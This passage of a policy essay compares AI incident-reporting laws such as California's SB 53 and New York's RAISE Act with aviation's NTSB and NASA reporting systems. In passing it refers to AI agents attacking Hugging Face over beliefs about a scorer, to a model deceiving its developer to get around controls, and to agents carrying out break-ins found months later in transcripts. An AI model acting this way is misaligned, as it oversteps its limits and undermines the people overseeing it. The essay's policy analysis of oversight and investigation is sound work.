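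SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements with an accurate account of the Hugging Face attack that left out what the agents believed about the scorer. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Several categories require death or injury, and another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. It isn't clear that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify.

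California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. That may help officials count incidents, but outsiders can't work out from a total what caused any one of them. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, which is useful for warnings but will rarely be enough time to establish a cause.

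### Reasons to keep records confidential

Publishing everything would also do harm. A transcript of a successful attack may contain working credentials or enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Customers whose messages appear in an agent's context haven't agreed to having them published. McCandlish's concern about giving competitors a roadmap is reasonable too, though it also serves the interests of a company that wants to protect its lead.

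Engineers may write less about what they suspect if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their notes, and fear of liability may make the company prefer not to look for a cause at all. Complete immunity would remove that fear, but it would also protect a company that knowingly submitted a false report, as Cruise admitted doing. It would be better to protect honest analysis and continue to punish concealment.

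Confidentiality about evidence becomes a bigger problem when experts disagree about how to interpret it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues in a personal capacity that the science of AI loss of control is too immature for the public to rely on opaque expert judgement. There are no settled methods for auditors to apply, so other researchers need to see the evidence and test the reasoning. Cotra was one of the investigators at OpenAI, where two capable teams disagreed about motive despite having access to much of the same material.

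A company can reduce the conflict by giving investigators the full record and publishing a version without credentials, personal data or reusable attack methods. The investigators should state what each redaction covers and whether their conclusions depend on the redacted material. The company can also give an outside party a hash of the full log at the start, which would make it easier to detect whether anyone secretly changed the log during a dispute.

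### What aviation can teach AI companies

Aviation is the usual model for handling these conflicts. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting systems in aviation and other safety-critical fields collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents, so investigators can study single cases and look for patterns across many. The laws on AI incidents mostly concern serious harm and would not cover many of the harmless failures that an aviation investigator would hope to learn from.

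In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents, and it also investigated the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in Tempe. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the agency that regulates them, and it can compel companies to hand over evidence. Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts, but the NTSB decides on the probable cause and writes the report. Courts can't admit that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which separates finding the cause from assigning liability.

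The other arrangement protects people who report their own mistakes. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA can't punish anyone who reports, which gives people more reason to trust it.

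An equivalent body for AI would improve on the terms at OpenAI because the company under investigation could not set the questions or control the report. Protected reporting might also have helped the OpenAI staff who saw the message board in June if they had suspected a problem but worried about raising it, though there is no evidence that fear kept them quiet.

AI incidents can also be harder to notice than aviation incidents. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows something went wrong, but nobody at Anthropic noticed its four break-ins until the company searched its transcripts, months after some of them had happened. A reporting system that depends on people coming forward would have missed them. AI companies would need a duty to search their records, as well as protection for people who report what they find.

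Trade secrets also make outside investigation difficult. An aircraft manufacturer has already shown its regulator much of the design before the aircraft carries passengers, but the cause of an AI agent's misconduct may lie in training methods that no regulator has examined and that the developer regards as its most valuable secret. An independent AI investigator would therefore need legal power to see those methods and strict rules against disclosing them. Without both, it would face the same redactions as METR.

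An AI investigator can restart an agent many times from the same point to see whether a different instruction would have prevented a failure. The NTSB can't do this for a crash, because it can't put the same crew and passengers back in the air. Restarting an agent this way works only if the developer has kept the model, the transcript and the environment, and lets someone else use them.
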